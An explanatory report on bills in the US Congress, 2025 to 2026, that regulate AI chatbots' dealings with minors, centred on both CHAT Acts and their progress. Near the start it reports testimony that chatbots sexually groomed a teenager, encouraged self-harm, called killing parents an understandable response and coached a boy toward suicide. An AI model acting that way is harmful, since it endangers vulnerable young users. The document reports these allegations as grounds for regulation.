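# The CHAT Act and Other Bills in Congress on Children and AI Chatbots, 2025–2026

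## Which bills on children and chatbots has Congress taken up, and how far have they got?

Since September 2025, members of the US Congress have introduced several bills on how AI chatbots may deal with children. None had become law by early December 2026. Parents argued for such laws on 16 September 2025, at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. The official record, the committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), lists five witnesses, including three parents whose families had sued. Megan Garcia of Florida alleged that chatbots on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters, had sexually groomed her son Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14. Matthew Raine of California said that ChatGPT had begun as a homework helper for his son Adam and ended by coaching him toward suicide; Adam was 16 when he died.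 A Texas mother, who testified as Jane Doe, said that Character.AI had encouraged her son to harm himself and had told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. He was living in a residential treatment center. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology, described tests of Meta's chatbot in which only about one in five conversations with obvious references to suicide led to appropriate help. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association asked Congress to stop chatbots from posing as psychologists. The subcommittee's chair, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, said he had invited the companies, but none sent a witness.

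The first of the bills was the Children Harmed by AI Technology Act, or CHAT Act. Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced it on 4 September, twelve days before the parents testified at the hearing.

### The terms and the procedure

Two of the three families blamed a product that people use for company, and the third blamed an all-purpose assistant. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, draws the same distinction. A companion chatbot, such as Character.AI or Replika, is an AI system built mainly to simulate friendship, romance or emotional support. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is an assistant for many tasks. The two kinds overlap in practice, because general-purpose chatbots also talk in a conversational tone, can recall earlier exchanges and often do not steer away from intimate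 subjects. A bill that covers only companion chatbots may miss the product in the Raine case. The briefing cites a 2026 survey in which one US adult in ten used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and one in 25 for companionship. It also cautions that much of what is known about the effects comes from short-term studies or from the companies.

Most of the bills also depend on companies knowing which users are children. Age verification means checking a user's age against evidence such as an identity document, a face scan or a payment record. Age assurance is a broader term for any way of establishing age, including estimating it from a person's face or behavior, or asking the person. Verifiable parental consent is permission that a company obtains by a method reasonably designed to show that it comes from the child's parent, such as a signed form or a card payment.

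That last phrase comes from the law already in force, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, or COPPA. Online services for children under 13, and other services that know a user is under 13, must get verifiable parental consent before they collect a child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the law. COPPA covers data and does not govern what a chatbot may tell a child. It also protects only children under 13, so Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine were both too old for it when they died. Most of the new bills define a minor as anyone under 18.

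After a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to the committee responsible for the subject. Most bills go no further. If the chair takes one up, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The bill then needs time on the floor, which the majority's leaders control. The Senate can pass a bill in minutes if no senator objects; otherwise its supporters usually need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. The House can pass a bill faster under suspension of the rules, which limits debate, bars floor amendments and requires the support of two thirds of the members voting. Both chambers must pass the same text before it can go to the president.

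### The record from September 2025 to August 2026

| Bill | Number | Lead sponsors | Furthest stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAT Act | S. 2714 | Husted | Introduction, 4 September 2025 |
| GUARD Act | S. 3062 | Hawley, Blumenthal | Senate Judiciary Committee approval, 30 April 2026 |
| KIDS Act | H.R. 7757 | Guthrie | House passage, 29 June 2026 |
| SAFE KIDS Act | S. 4855 | Curtis, Schiff | Introduction, June 2026 |
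| CHAT Act 2.0 | S. 5154 | Husted, Kim | Introduction, 28 July 2026 |
| Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) | S. 1748 | Blackburn, Blumenthal | Senate Commerce Committee approval, 5 August 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act | S. 4407 | Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff | Senate Commerce Committee approval, 5 August 2026 |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | S. 4199 | Markey | Senate Commerce Committee approval, 5 August 2026 |
| Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act | S. 5171 | Duckworth, Murkowski | Senate Commerce Committee approval, 5 August 2026 |

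Husted introduced the CHAT Act without cosponsors, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act*, 2025). The bill would make companies verify ages and obtain a parent's consent before a minor could use a companion chatbot. A related House bill with the same name, H.R. 7218, defines the products it covers more narrowly.

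The GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, advanced more easily. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on 28 October 2025, six weeks after the hearing. Both sit on the Judiciary Committee, which took up the bill. The 22-member committee approved it without a dissenting vote on 30 April 2026, as Hawley's office announced in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The House has a related bill, H.R. 8623, which defines an AI companion differently.

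House leaders focused on a single package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, which combines 12 bills. Its sponsor is Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee. The package includes the SAFE BOTs Act, which deals with chatbots, and the House's own version of KOSA, which covers online platforms generally. The committee approved it in March 2026 by 28 votes to 24, with every Democrat against. According to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*, Democrats objected that the text would preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject, limiting states' power to pass stronger protections. They also objected that it lacked a duty of care, a legal obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

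In June the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, reached a compromise with Guthrie that let states keep and pass laws stricter than the federal standard, but he gave way on a duty of care, which the new version left out. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) describes the compromise, which also added privacy protections for minors' data and a federal registry of data brokers. Pallone called the result "a floor, not the ceiling". On 29 June the House passed the package under suspension of the rules by 267 votes to 117, eleven more than the required two-thirds. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as the first vote by the full House on children's online safety. Critics objected to the expedited procedure as well as the contents. In an article reproduced on Techdirt's *kids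 act* page, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that lawmakers were moving a whole collection of proposals at once without debating each on its merits.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, introduced the CHATBOT Act in April with Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Adam Schiff. The bill centers on family accounts that let parents oversee a child's use. Curtis and Schiff introduced a second bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, on 23 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

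On 28 July 2026, Husted introduced a second version of his bill, the U.S. Senate's *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act 2.0* (2026), this time with a Democratic partner, Andy Kim of New Jersey. His office's announcement, *Husted, Kim lead bipartisan bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots* (2026), presents it as an update that sorts chatbots into three tiers by purpose and meets several industry concerns. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, where the first CHAT Act was already pending.

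Eight days later, on 5 August, that committee held a markup on children's online safety. The agenda, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session 24* (2026), lists five bills, and neither CHAT Act is among them. Short notice does not fully explain the omission. The Senate numbers bills in order of introduction, and the toy safety bill on the agenda, S. 5171, has a higher number than CHAT Act 2.0, so the committee could evidently take up a bill that new when its chair wanted to. Cruz also had his own chatbot bill on the agenda.

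The committee approved four of the five bills by voice vote, which leaves no recorded count: KOSA, the CHATBOT Act, Massachusetts Democrat Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, and the toy safety bill, which mainly orders a study and an action plan. Members adopted two of Kim's amendments to the CHATBOT Act, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The fifth bill, the SCREEN Act on age checks for pornography sites, won a party-line vote of 15 to 13, but too few senators attended in person for the result to stand under Senate rules, so the committee must vote again.

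### What stands between the bills and a law

After the markup, Cruz said he would seek passage on the Senate floor and keep negotiating with the House (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no Senate floor vote on any of the chatbot bills or on KOSA.

The main obstacle has little to do with chatbots. KOSA's Senate sponsors want platforms to owe minors a duty of care, which the House package leaves out. A week before the House passed the revised text, Blumenthal called it "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who leads on KOSA, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also opposed it. Guthrie's side has an argument beyond party advantage for leaving the duty out, since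 free speech groups think it would push platforms to suppress lawful material, and the courts might agree. Pallone responds to the Senate that the June text lets states impose such a duty themselves.

The two chambers reached a similar impasse in 2024, when the Senate passed a package containing KOSA, including its duty of care, by 91 votes to 3 and the House never passed it. In 2026 the House has passed its own bill, which includes chatbot rules. Those rules are now held up by the dispute over social media, although the senators' published objections to the package concern the duty of care and state law. Congress could deal with chatbots separately. The Senate has standalone chatbot bills ready for the floor, and it can act quickly when no senator objects. In March it passed COPPA 2.0, an update to COPPA, by unanimous consent on the same day as the House committee's party-line vote. The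 House would still have to take up any chatbot bill the Senate passed.

In June 2026 the White House was negotiating a different deal with key senators, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes a report by Axios. The package would block state AI laws for three years, and in exchange Congress would pass KOSA, a federal age-verification requirement and the NO FAKES Act, which targets unauthorized digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness. Blackburn was leading the work on the text.

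This trade looks poor for children who use chatbots. The Congressional Research Service notes that some states have already passed safeguards or restrictions on minors' use of chatbots, and a three-year block could suspend those laws unless it made an exception for them. The measures offered in return included none of the chatbot bills. It is also unclear whether the offer survived the summer, since neither Liu's discussion of the August markup nor the autumn coverage of online safety negotiations mentions it.

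A bill that cannot get floor time can sometimes be added to one that Congress must pass. The usual choice is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, which Congress has enacted every year for more than six decades. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. In November there was news of online safety text in the Senate's version, written by Hawley and Richard Durbin, who led the September 2025 hearing. This text is separate from the chatbot bills. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that it would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly aided the abuse.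 It would also penalize certain platforms that failed to report child sexual abuse material. The provision is in a manager's amendment, a package of changes put together by a bill's floor managers. Mollenkamp mentions no chatbot bill in that package.

All of these routes have little time left, and Husted has the least. On 3 November 2026 he lost Ohio's special Senate election to Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who had held the state's other seat until 2025. Brown led by 48.5 percent to 46.6 with 88 percent of the estimated vote counted (Stevenson, 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*). Husted had held the seat by appointment since January 2025, and under Ohio law his term ends on 15 December. A spokesman for Ohio's secretary of state said Husted would serve until then (Marietta Times, 2026, *Ohio’s US Senator-elect Sherrod Brown could get an early start in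 Washington*). Brown can take over that day only if the Senate is in session; if it has already adjourned, he must wait until 3 January 2027, as he explains in *Answering your questions* (Brown, 2026). He lists the war with Iran, tariffs and corruption as his priorities there and does not mention chatbots.

The 119th Congress also ends on 3 January, and every bill that has not passed both chambers lapses with it. That includes the KIDS Act, which received 267 votes, and the GUARD Act, which its committee approved unanimously. A sponsor who wants to continue must reintroduce the bill in the 120th Congress, under a new number, and start over in committee. KOSA's sponsors introduced it in 2022 and again in 2023, and S. 1748 is their third attempt. Committee chairs may also change. Senate Democrats are arguing over which of them should be majority leader, and a Democratic majority would replace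 Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. Kim's term runs until January 2031, so he could reintroduce CHAT Act 2.0 without Husted.

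## What would the CHAT Act require, and what changed in its second version?

Husted is the lead sponsor of both CHAT Acts. The first would mainly restrict access, by requiring companies to establish every user's age and get a parent's permission before a minor could start talking to a companion chatbot. The second, which he introduced with Kim, relaxes those requirements and adds rules on how the chatbot behaves once a minor is using it.

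### The first bill

S. 2714 would apply to companion chatbots, which the U.S. Senate text defines as AI systems whose "primary purpose" is to simulate friendship, companionship, therapeutic conversation, or "interpersonal or emotional interaction" more generally. Anyone who offers such a system to people in the United States would have to comply, whatever the size of the business. The bill defines a minor as anyone under 18.

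Everyone who uses a companion chatbot, including adults, would need an account. On the day the law took effect, a year after enactment, companies would have to freeze all existing accounts and restore each one only after the user supplied age information that the company could verify. New users would go through the same check when they signed up. Under the bill, companies could use any commercially available method "reasonably designed to ensure accuracy", and could use the data only to check ages, obtain consent and keep compliance records.

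If the age check identified a minor, the company would have to link the child's account to a parent's account, verify the parent's account, and obtain verifiable parental consent before letting the child use the chatbot. It would have to tell the parent immediately about any exchange in which the child expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. It would also have to block the child entirely from any companion chatbot that engages in sexually explicit communication, rather than block only the explicit replies.

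Companies would have to monitor conversations for talk of suicide and show the child and the parent the contact details for the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. They would also have to notify every user, of any age, that the chatbot is not human, using a pop-up at the start of a conversation and at least every 60 minutes after that.

According to *Husted leads bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots, sexual content* (2025), a summary from Sen. Jon Husted's office, the Lifeline details would appear for any user who discusses suicide. But the bill defines suicidal ideation as something a minor expresses, so this requirement would not cover adults.

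The FTC would treat a violation as a breach of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices, and state attorneys general could sue for injunctions, damages or restitution on behalf of their residents. Neither version of the CHAT Act gives parents a right to sue.

The bill also offers a safe harbor that shields a company from liability if it meets three conditions. The company must have relied in good faith on the age information a user provided, complied with guidance that the FTC would issue within 180 days of enactment, and reasonably followed accepted standards for age verification. A company that merely asked users for their age would fail the third condition. The protection is oddly broad because it covers any violation of the Act. A company with a good age check might therefore escape liability for failing to alert a parent, unless the FTC's guidance also dealt with alerts.

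### Husted's reasons and the critics' objections

Husted argued that adults, including the people who build chatbots, are responsible for protecting children from explicit content and from encouragement to harm themselves. His announcement cited the Texas teenager whose mother testified at the September 2025 hearing. He told Hometown Stations (2025), an Ohio broadcaster, that AI can be "an incredible productivity tool" but can also lead teenagers toward harm.

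Count on Mothers, a group that surveys American mothers, endorsed the bill and reported that 97 percent of them want the federal government to make technology companies prevent and reduce harm to minors. That figure measures support for regulation in general, and a mother who agrees with the statement could still object to scanning her passport so that her son can use an app.

The main organized opposition came on the day of the hearing, when thirteen organizations led by the Taxpayers Protection Alliance wrote to Cruz and Cantwell at the Commerce Committee (TPA Coalition, 2025). Most of the signers were free-market groups, joined by NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, and by Stop Child Predators.

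They first objected that the bill was too broad. They argued that conversation is interpersonal by nature, so a bill about simulating "interpersonal" interaction would cover ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and probably also Siri, customer service chats and video game characters. The Consumer Choice Center's *The CHAT Act* added Duolingo, a language-learning app whose paying users can practice with a chatbot. This reading gives little weight to the words "primary purpose". A customer service chatbot is there to handle requests such as refunds, and its friendly manner is incidental. The signers had a better case about the large assistants. Sparzynski and Frei (2025), in *Breaking Down The CHAT Act*, thought it reasonable to regulate apps such as Replika but likewise warned that the definition could extend to ChatGPT, learning apps and games.

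The second complaint concerned personal data. The coalition wrote that verifying ages usually means collecting identity documents or face scans, and that verifying parents would mean collecting proof that an adult is the child's legal guardian. The bill does not mention either kind of evidence, but it does require companies to verify the parental account, which would probably be hard to do reliably without some proof of the relationship.

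The fear of leaks is based on real cases. The coalition pointed to TeaOnHer, a dating-gossip app where journalists got hold of users' driver's licenses and selfies in about ten minutes. Sparzynski and Frei described a breach of identity photos that Discord, a chat platform, had used for age checks, and another leak that exposed intimate conversations of 400,000 users of two companion apps. The second leak involved no identity documents, but if the companies had held them, strangers could have matched the conversations to names. The bill's limit on data use would reduce that danger but not remove it, since companies could keep whatever they needed for compliance records.

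The coalition also argued that small developers would struggle most, because they have less money for compliance and less experience protecting sensitive data. David McGarry, research director of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, repeated much of the letter in *Jon Husted's AI age verification bill is dangerous for children's privacy* (Washington Examiner, 2025) and wondered whether Husted had meant the definition to be so broad.

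Other critics worried about children who would lose access to help. In Reason's *Lawmakers Want To Shield Kids From AI Chatbots* (2025), Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, one of the signers, objected that the bill puts therapeutic chatbots in the same category as companions. The article cites a study of women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones. Scores on one anxiety scale fell 30 percent among those who used a chatbot daily and 45 percent among those who had conventional psychotherapy. This is some evidence that a chatbot can help when therapists are scarce, but the patients were not American teenagers, and the bill would let a minor use such a tool with a parent's consent.

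Both the consent requirement and the alert are barriers for some of them. A teenager who knows that any mention of suicide goes straight to a parent may decide not to mention it. There is little direct evidence for this, but Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* describes a similar mechanism, linking users' candor to the fact that chatbot companies generally do not contact the police. However, a parent who hears nothing cannot intervene, and the bill's supporters can reasonably hold that a frightened parent is better than an uninformed one. The first bill resolves this trade-off entirely in favor of telling the parent, with no exception for a child whose parent is the cause of the distress.

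### The second bill

CHAT Act 2.0 keeps the "primary purpose" test but requires that the chatbot simulate a relationship "across multiple interactions". The U.S. Senate text excludes chatbots that can neither remember nor build on what a user has told them, such as assistants with pre-programmed answers. It also excludes chatbots built for a narrow task, including customer service, business operations, productivity and research. Standalone voice assistants are excluded if they neither sustain relationships nor try to elicit emotion, and so are video game characters that can talk only about the game.

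Most of these exclusions are older than the second bill. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, included similar ones in his October 2025 House version of the first CHAT Act, which was drafted five weeks after the coalition's letter. He also deleted the word "interpersonal", the basis of the coalition's complaint, but Husted and Kim put it back.

The second version also widened the definition of a companion chatbot in one respect, by adding chatbots that exist primarily for education, including tutoring. Critics of the first bill had cited Duolingo as an example of absurd overreach. The second bill would probably cover Duolingo's chatbot by design, unless the company could show that language practice is a "highly specialized and narrow task".

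Companies would have to take reasonable measures to stop their companion chatbots from doing the following:

- encouraging or normalizing suicide, self-harm or physical violence
- engaging in sexually explicit communication with a minor
- misleading a minor into thinking the chatbot is human
- claiming to be a licensed medical or mental health professional
- creating emotional dependency, simulating a romance with a minor or leading a minor to see the chatbot as an emotional partner
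- helping anyone to make, solicit or distribute child sexual abuse material

This list is the largest addition. The first bill regulated access, notices and alerts but put almost no limits on the chatbot's replies, so a minor with a parent's consent could still have used a companion chatbot that encouraged self-harm. The new provision works as a duty of care, although the bill does not use that term. It addresses what Garcia and the Texas mother alleged much more directly than an age check does.

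Further duties depend on which of three tiers a chatbot belongs to.

| | Tier I: educational | Tier II: companion | Tier III: therapeutic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use by minors | Allowed | Allowed | Only under a licensed medical or mental health professional |
| "Not human" notice to minors | At the start, then every 3 hours | At the start, then every 60 minutes | At the start, then every 60 minutes |
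| Reminder to take a break | None | Every 90 minutes | Every 60 minutes |
| Response to talk of suicide | Parental alert | Parental alert and referral to the 988 crisis line; no crisis counseling | As in tier II, plus referral to licensed professionals |
| Memory of earlier conversations with a minor | No rule | Banned, except as needed to comply with the Act | No rule |

The memory ban may change the product most. A chatbot that can't remember a 15-year-old's earlier conversations is a much weaker companion, which is presumably the ban's purpose. But the ban could also make the crisis rules harder to follow. Chatbots respond fairly well when someone states a plan to die but are unreliable with vaguer remarks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. In one test, a user mentioned wondering about death lately, and the chatbot treated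 the remark as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Earlier conversations might show what such a remark means. The compliance exception could allow a company to keep them for that purpose, though a cautious lawyer might advise against relying on it.

The tiers are less distinct than the table suggests, because they depend partly on how people "reasonably" use a product, a term the bill does not define. A companion chatbot that people reasonably use for therapeutic support belongs in tier III, where minors need professional supervision, rather than tier II. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2025 survey in which 12 percent of teenagers used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. The bill could therefore treat a company's companion as a therapeutic chatbot if young users confide in it.

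Tier I has the opposite problem, because an educational chatbot qualifies only if it is not capable of offering companionship, and few tutors built on a modern language model would meet that condition. A tutor that could offer companionship, but that nobody used as a companion, would fit none of the three tiers, so only the general duties would apply to it.

The data rules would cover all tiers. Companies could not target advertising at minors based on their conversations, inferred emotions or behavioral profiles. They would need verifiable parental consent to sell or share a minor's data and would have to give minors a simple way to delete their chat history. For therapeutic chatbots, they would also have to document the training data and follow health privacy safeguards chosen by the FTC.

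### What the rewrite gave up and gained

The second bill replaces age verification with "age assurance that includes the age and date of birth" of the user. It does not define age assurance or require accuracy, so a 13-year-old who types a false birth year may satisfy it. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that signed the 2025 letter, interprets the provision as self-reporting and approves of it. The FTC could require more, since the bill lets it write binding rules. The second bill also drops the freeze on existing accounts. Because the age requirement applies to people opening an account, a teenager who already has one might never face it.

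The second version similarly weakens the parental consent requirement. If the date of birth shows that the user is a minor, the user or a parent must provide a parent's contact details, and the company must turn on controls that let the parent monitor and limit use. Nobody has to confirm that the contact details belong to a parent or that the parent agrees. A child could enter another email address of their own, and the suicide alerts would go there.

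The parental consent requirement still partly applies to children under 13 through COPPA, because a company that has collected a date of birth knows which users that law covers. Users aged 13 to 17, the age group of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, lose the protection.

Removing the safe harbor partly offsets the weaker age check. The tier rules protect every user who is a minor, whether or not the company knows it. If a 15-year-old claims to be 30 and the companion remembers yesterday's conversation, then under a literal reading the company has broken the memory ban, and it can no longer defend itself by saying it relied on the user in good faith. The FTC might well decline to pursue such a case. But a careful company would still have reason to estimate or verify ages more strictly than the bill requires, which could bring back the face scans that critics thought they had removed. The second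 version also gives companies 180 days to prepare, down from a year in the first.

The sponsors' summaries do not mention these trade-offs, and they list a safeguard that is hard to find in the bill. Senator Husted's office and *Senators Kim and Husted Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children* (Office of Sen. Andy Kim, 2026) both list "pre-deployment risk assessments" for higher-risk systems. The nearest provision is a risk management program for tier III, under which employees would monitor the chatbots, learn about crisis de-escalation and keep records, all of which can happen after release. The bill also orders a federal study of harms from tier II and tier III chatbots, but companies would not have to wait for its results before releasing a product.

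Kim, who has two young sons, says the bill is needed because parents want "peace of mind" and safeguards have to keep up with the technology. Earlier in July he introduced a separate bill, the Digital Age Assurance Act, which would create age reporting requirements to keep children away from unsuitable content. That may explain why he was willing to do without a strict age check in this bill, though neither senator has given a reason for the change.

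The second version best addresses the coalition's objections to requiring identity documents and proof of guardianship for access, though a company that wanted to share a minor's data would still have to verify a parent. It also addresses much of the complaint that the bill was too broad. It does little for small developers, who would get a cheaper age check but less time to comply and no safe harbor.

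The second bill restricts minors' access to help more than the first. Under the first, a parent's consent was enough for a minor to use a therapeutic chatbot, but under the second, a licensed professional must supervise. That is a sensible precaution where professionals are available, but shortages affect more than 122 million Americans, according to ITIF. The second bill also keeps the parental alerts, still without an exception for unsafe homes, and its new monitoring controls may further deter some teenagers from seeking help. ITIF makes a similar point about the CHATBOT Act, arguing that many young people use chatbots to discuss sexuality, health or relationships in private, and that not every parent who reads the conversation will have the child's interests at heart.

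### A teenager who uses ChatGPT for company

If a 16-year-old boy started using ChatGPT for homework and after some months talked to it every night about feeling alone, OpenAI's duties under the first bill would depend on how its definition is read. If simulating conversation is enough to meet the definition, as the coalition feared, OpenAI would have to verify the boy's age, get a parent's consent and report any talk of suicide. If "primary purpose" has its ordinary meaning, OpenAI would have a good defense. The Congressional Research Service notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both say their chatbots are not designed for emotional support but accept that people use them for it.

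The second bill makes that defense stronger. Its tiers apply only to products that exist primarily for education or simulated relationships. None of them is for general-purpose chatbots, although ITIF praises the tiers for separating those chatbots from companions. The bill's exclusions don't clearly cover ChatGPT, since it isn't built for a narrow task, but it doesn't need an exclusion if its primary purpose already keeps it out of the tiers. How the boy in the Raine case used ChatGPT would matter only if a tier applied. The bill's alerts and its ban on encouraging suicide therefore probably wouldn't apply to the product he used.

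State attorneys general have criticized similar wording in the KIDS Act, whose chatbot rules exempt chat functions "incidental" to a platform's primary purpose. In a letter released by the Hawaii Attorney General (2026), they called this exemption a "gaping enforcement loophole." Kim could narrow the gap in his bill by moving the words "reasonably used" from the tiers into the definition of a companion chatbot. The bill might then cover ChatGPT, but the coalition's first complaint would apply again.

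## What do the other chatbot bills require?

The CHATBOT Act would cover the general-purpose chatbots that CHAT Act 2.0 would probably miss, because it is not limited to products built for companionship. Its lead sponsors, Cruz and Schatz, introduced it in April. The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) defines a chatbot as AI that holds open-ended conversations and gives unscripted answers. It excludes tools with a narrow purpose, such as customer service, and products that mainly teach. ChatGPT would meet the definition whether a teenager used it for schoolwork or companionship.

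The April text applied only to websites and apps whose "primary function" was to provide a chatbot. Later revisions removed that limit, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon. The bill could therefore also cover an assistant inside a social media app. On 5 August the Commerce Committee approved a replacement text by Cruz, Schatz and Curtis. Its sponsors say it keeps the April text's basic system of parental control and adds rules on suicide and obscene material.

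A separate House bill, H.R. 7985, has the same short name. Rep. Kevin Mullin's office describes the House CHATBOT Act as a bill that would stop companies from implying that a chatbot holds a medical, legal or financial license.

### Family accounts and parental consent

Under the Senate bill, a child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account, which a parent controls. The April text would let the parent limit the child's time and switch off unprompted messages from the chatbot, rewards, push notifications and purchases. The parent could also decide how long the chatbot may use what the child has told it. Every setting would default to its most protective option. Parents could read a full record of the conversations, use tools to "monitor, analyze, and understand" them, and receive an alert if the child tried to get around the controls.

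OpenAI already bars children under 13 from ChatGPT, and Anthropic bars everyone under 18 from Claude, as the digital rights group EFF notes in *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). A nine-year-old who uses ChatGPT today is breaking its terms, probably without supervision. The family account would give companies a standard way to admit that child with a parent supervising, though the April text does not require them to admit children at all.

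For users aged 13 to 17, the company would have to notify a parent and get verifiable parental consent before the teenager could open an account. A family account would be optional, but without one the company would lock the settings at the most protective level. A parent who wanted to relax the settings for a 17-year-old would therefore have to open a family account, which comes with monitoring tools, even if the parent never meant to use them.

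The bill is less strict about establishing age. Its duties apply when a company knows a user is a minor, which includes cases where a reasonable person would have known from the circumstances. The April text expressly does not require age verification, and it does not require government identification for parental consent. Teenagers would need consent only to open an account, so a 15-year-old could use a chatbot that needs no login without it. Companies would have to close existing accounts they knew belonged to minors without the required family account or consent, and delete the data.

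The FTC would enforce the whole bill, but under the April text, state attorneys general could sue only over the rules on family accounts and consent. *CHATBOT Act*, the Senate Commerce Committee's summary of the introduced bill, also lists a National Science Foundation study of how chatbots affect children's mental health and relationships.

### The additions from the SAFE KIDS Act

Curtis and Schiff, who cosponsor the CHATBOT Act, included stricter age rules in their own bill, the SAFE KIDS Act. According to the *SAFE KIDS Act* summary from Sen. John Curtis' office (2026), a company would have to treat every user as a child unless it had verified that the person was at least 18. It would have to use age-estimation technology, although it could sometimes rely on an age signal from an app store or operating system. A one-page summary from Curtis' office also lists yearly independent safety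 audits and a system for reporting incidents.

The committee's substitute took other parts of that bill. After the markup, Curtis' office listed the provisions that had carried over:

- regular reminders that the user is talking to AI
- a ban on materially assisting a minor in planning or attempting suicide
- a ban on providing obscene material to minors
- notice to a parent, and referral to outside crisis resources, when a minor asks about committing suicide

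Neither age estimation nor the audits are on the list.

Cruz described weaker duties in prepared remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee. He said companies would have to make "reasonable efforts" to keep chatbots from presenting obscene material or facilitating suicidal ideation. Under that standard, a company that had properly tested its safeguards could defend itself even if they failed badly in one conversation. He also said companies would notify parents when the minor was connected to a family account. Parents who consented to their 16-year-old using ChatGPT but declined a family account would receive no alert.

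That is a reasonable compromise, whereas both CHAT Acts would have the parent told. It might let a teenager in an unsafe home ask for help without the message reaching the person who makes the home unsafe. But the parent, not the teenager, makes the choice, and most parents would make it before they had any reason to worry.

The ban on obscene material may cover less than it appears to, because obscenity is a narrow category in American law and a sexual conversation can be explicit without meeting the legal test. The sponsors' summaries don't mention bans on simulated romance or posing as a therapist, both of which CHAT Act 2.0 includes.

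The committee's announcement lists Kim's two amendments to the CHATBOT Act only as "Kim 1" and "Kim 2", so it is unclear from the announcement whether they carried over parts of CHAT Act 2.0. The overlap between the two bills is only weak evidence that they did, because Curtis' office traces the reminders, crisis referrals and parental notices to the SAFE KIDS Act. The sponsors' accounts of the amended bill do not mention the most distinctive features of CHAT Act 2.0, such as the three tiers or professional supervision of therapeutic chatbots.

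### The Youth AI Privacy Act

Markey's bill leaves much less to parents and instead regulates what companies may do with a minor's data and which features they may build. The replacement text he took into the markup, the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), applies to AI that adapts its replies and simulates "interpersonal interaction", which is broad enough to cover ChatGPT. Like the CHATBOT Act's, its requirements depend on what a company knows about a user's age, and it does not require age verification.

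The text would ban advertising to minors through chatbots, including product recommendations materially affected by a financial connection. Companies could not build profiles of minors' personalities or train AI models on their data, except to find and fix risks to users. They would also have to remove badges, rewards for time spent, push notifications, unprompted messages and typing bubbles, the moving dots that suggest someone is composing a reply.

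The main dispute was over chatbot memory. The bill as introduced in March required the FTC to limit how long a chatbot could use a minor's personal data to shape its replies. Markey agreed to drop that rulemaking and wrote limits into the bill instead. A session would end 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after it began, whichever came first, and the chatbot could not use personal data from an earlier session. A minor who wrote once each evening would therefore start a new session every day, while one who wrote every few hours would start one after three days. A parent could extend a session to as much as 30 days by giving verifiable consent.

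The committee voted 15 to 13, along party lines, to adopt Cruz's amendment removing the 30-day ceiling, LaCasse reports in *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills*. Cruz argued that parents should be able to choose a longer period because memory makes a chatbot more useful for tasks such as learning a language, according to Liu. Cantwell replied that unlimited memory was a risk to children. Markey was concerned that long, highly personalized exchanges can deepen a child's attachment and make safeguards less effective. Casper (2026) reported in *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* that the ceiling had survived, but the committee's list of adopted amendments includes Cruz's, which supports LaCasse's account.

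A parent could now probably let a chatbot remember a child's conversations indefinitely. It is less clear what would happen to those conversations if the parent did nothing. LaCasse writes that the amendment also targeted automatic deletion by default, but Cruz said in the debate that a default period "makes sense".

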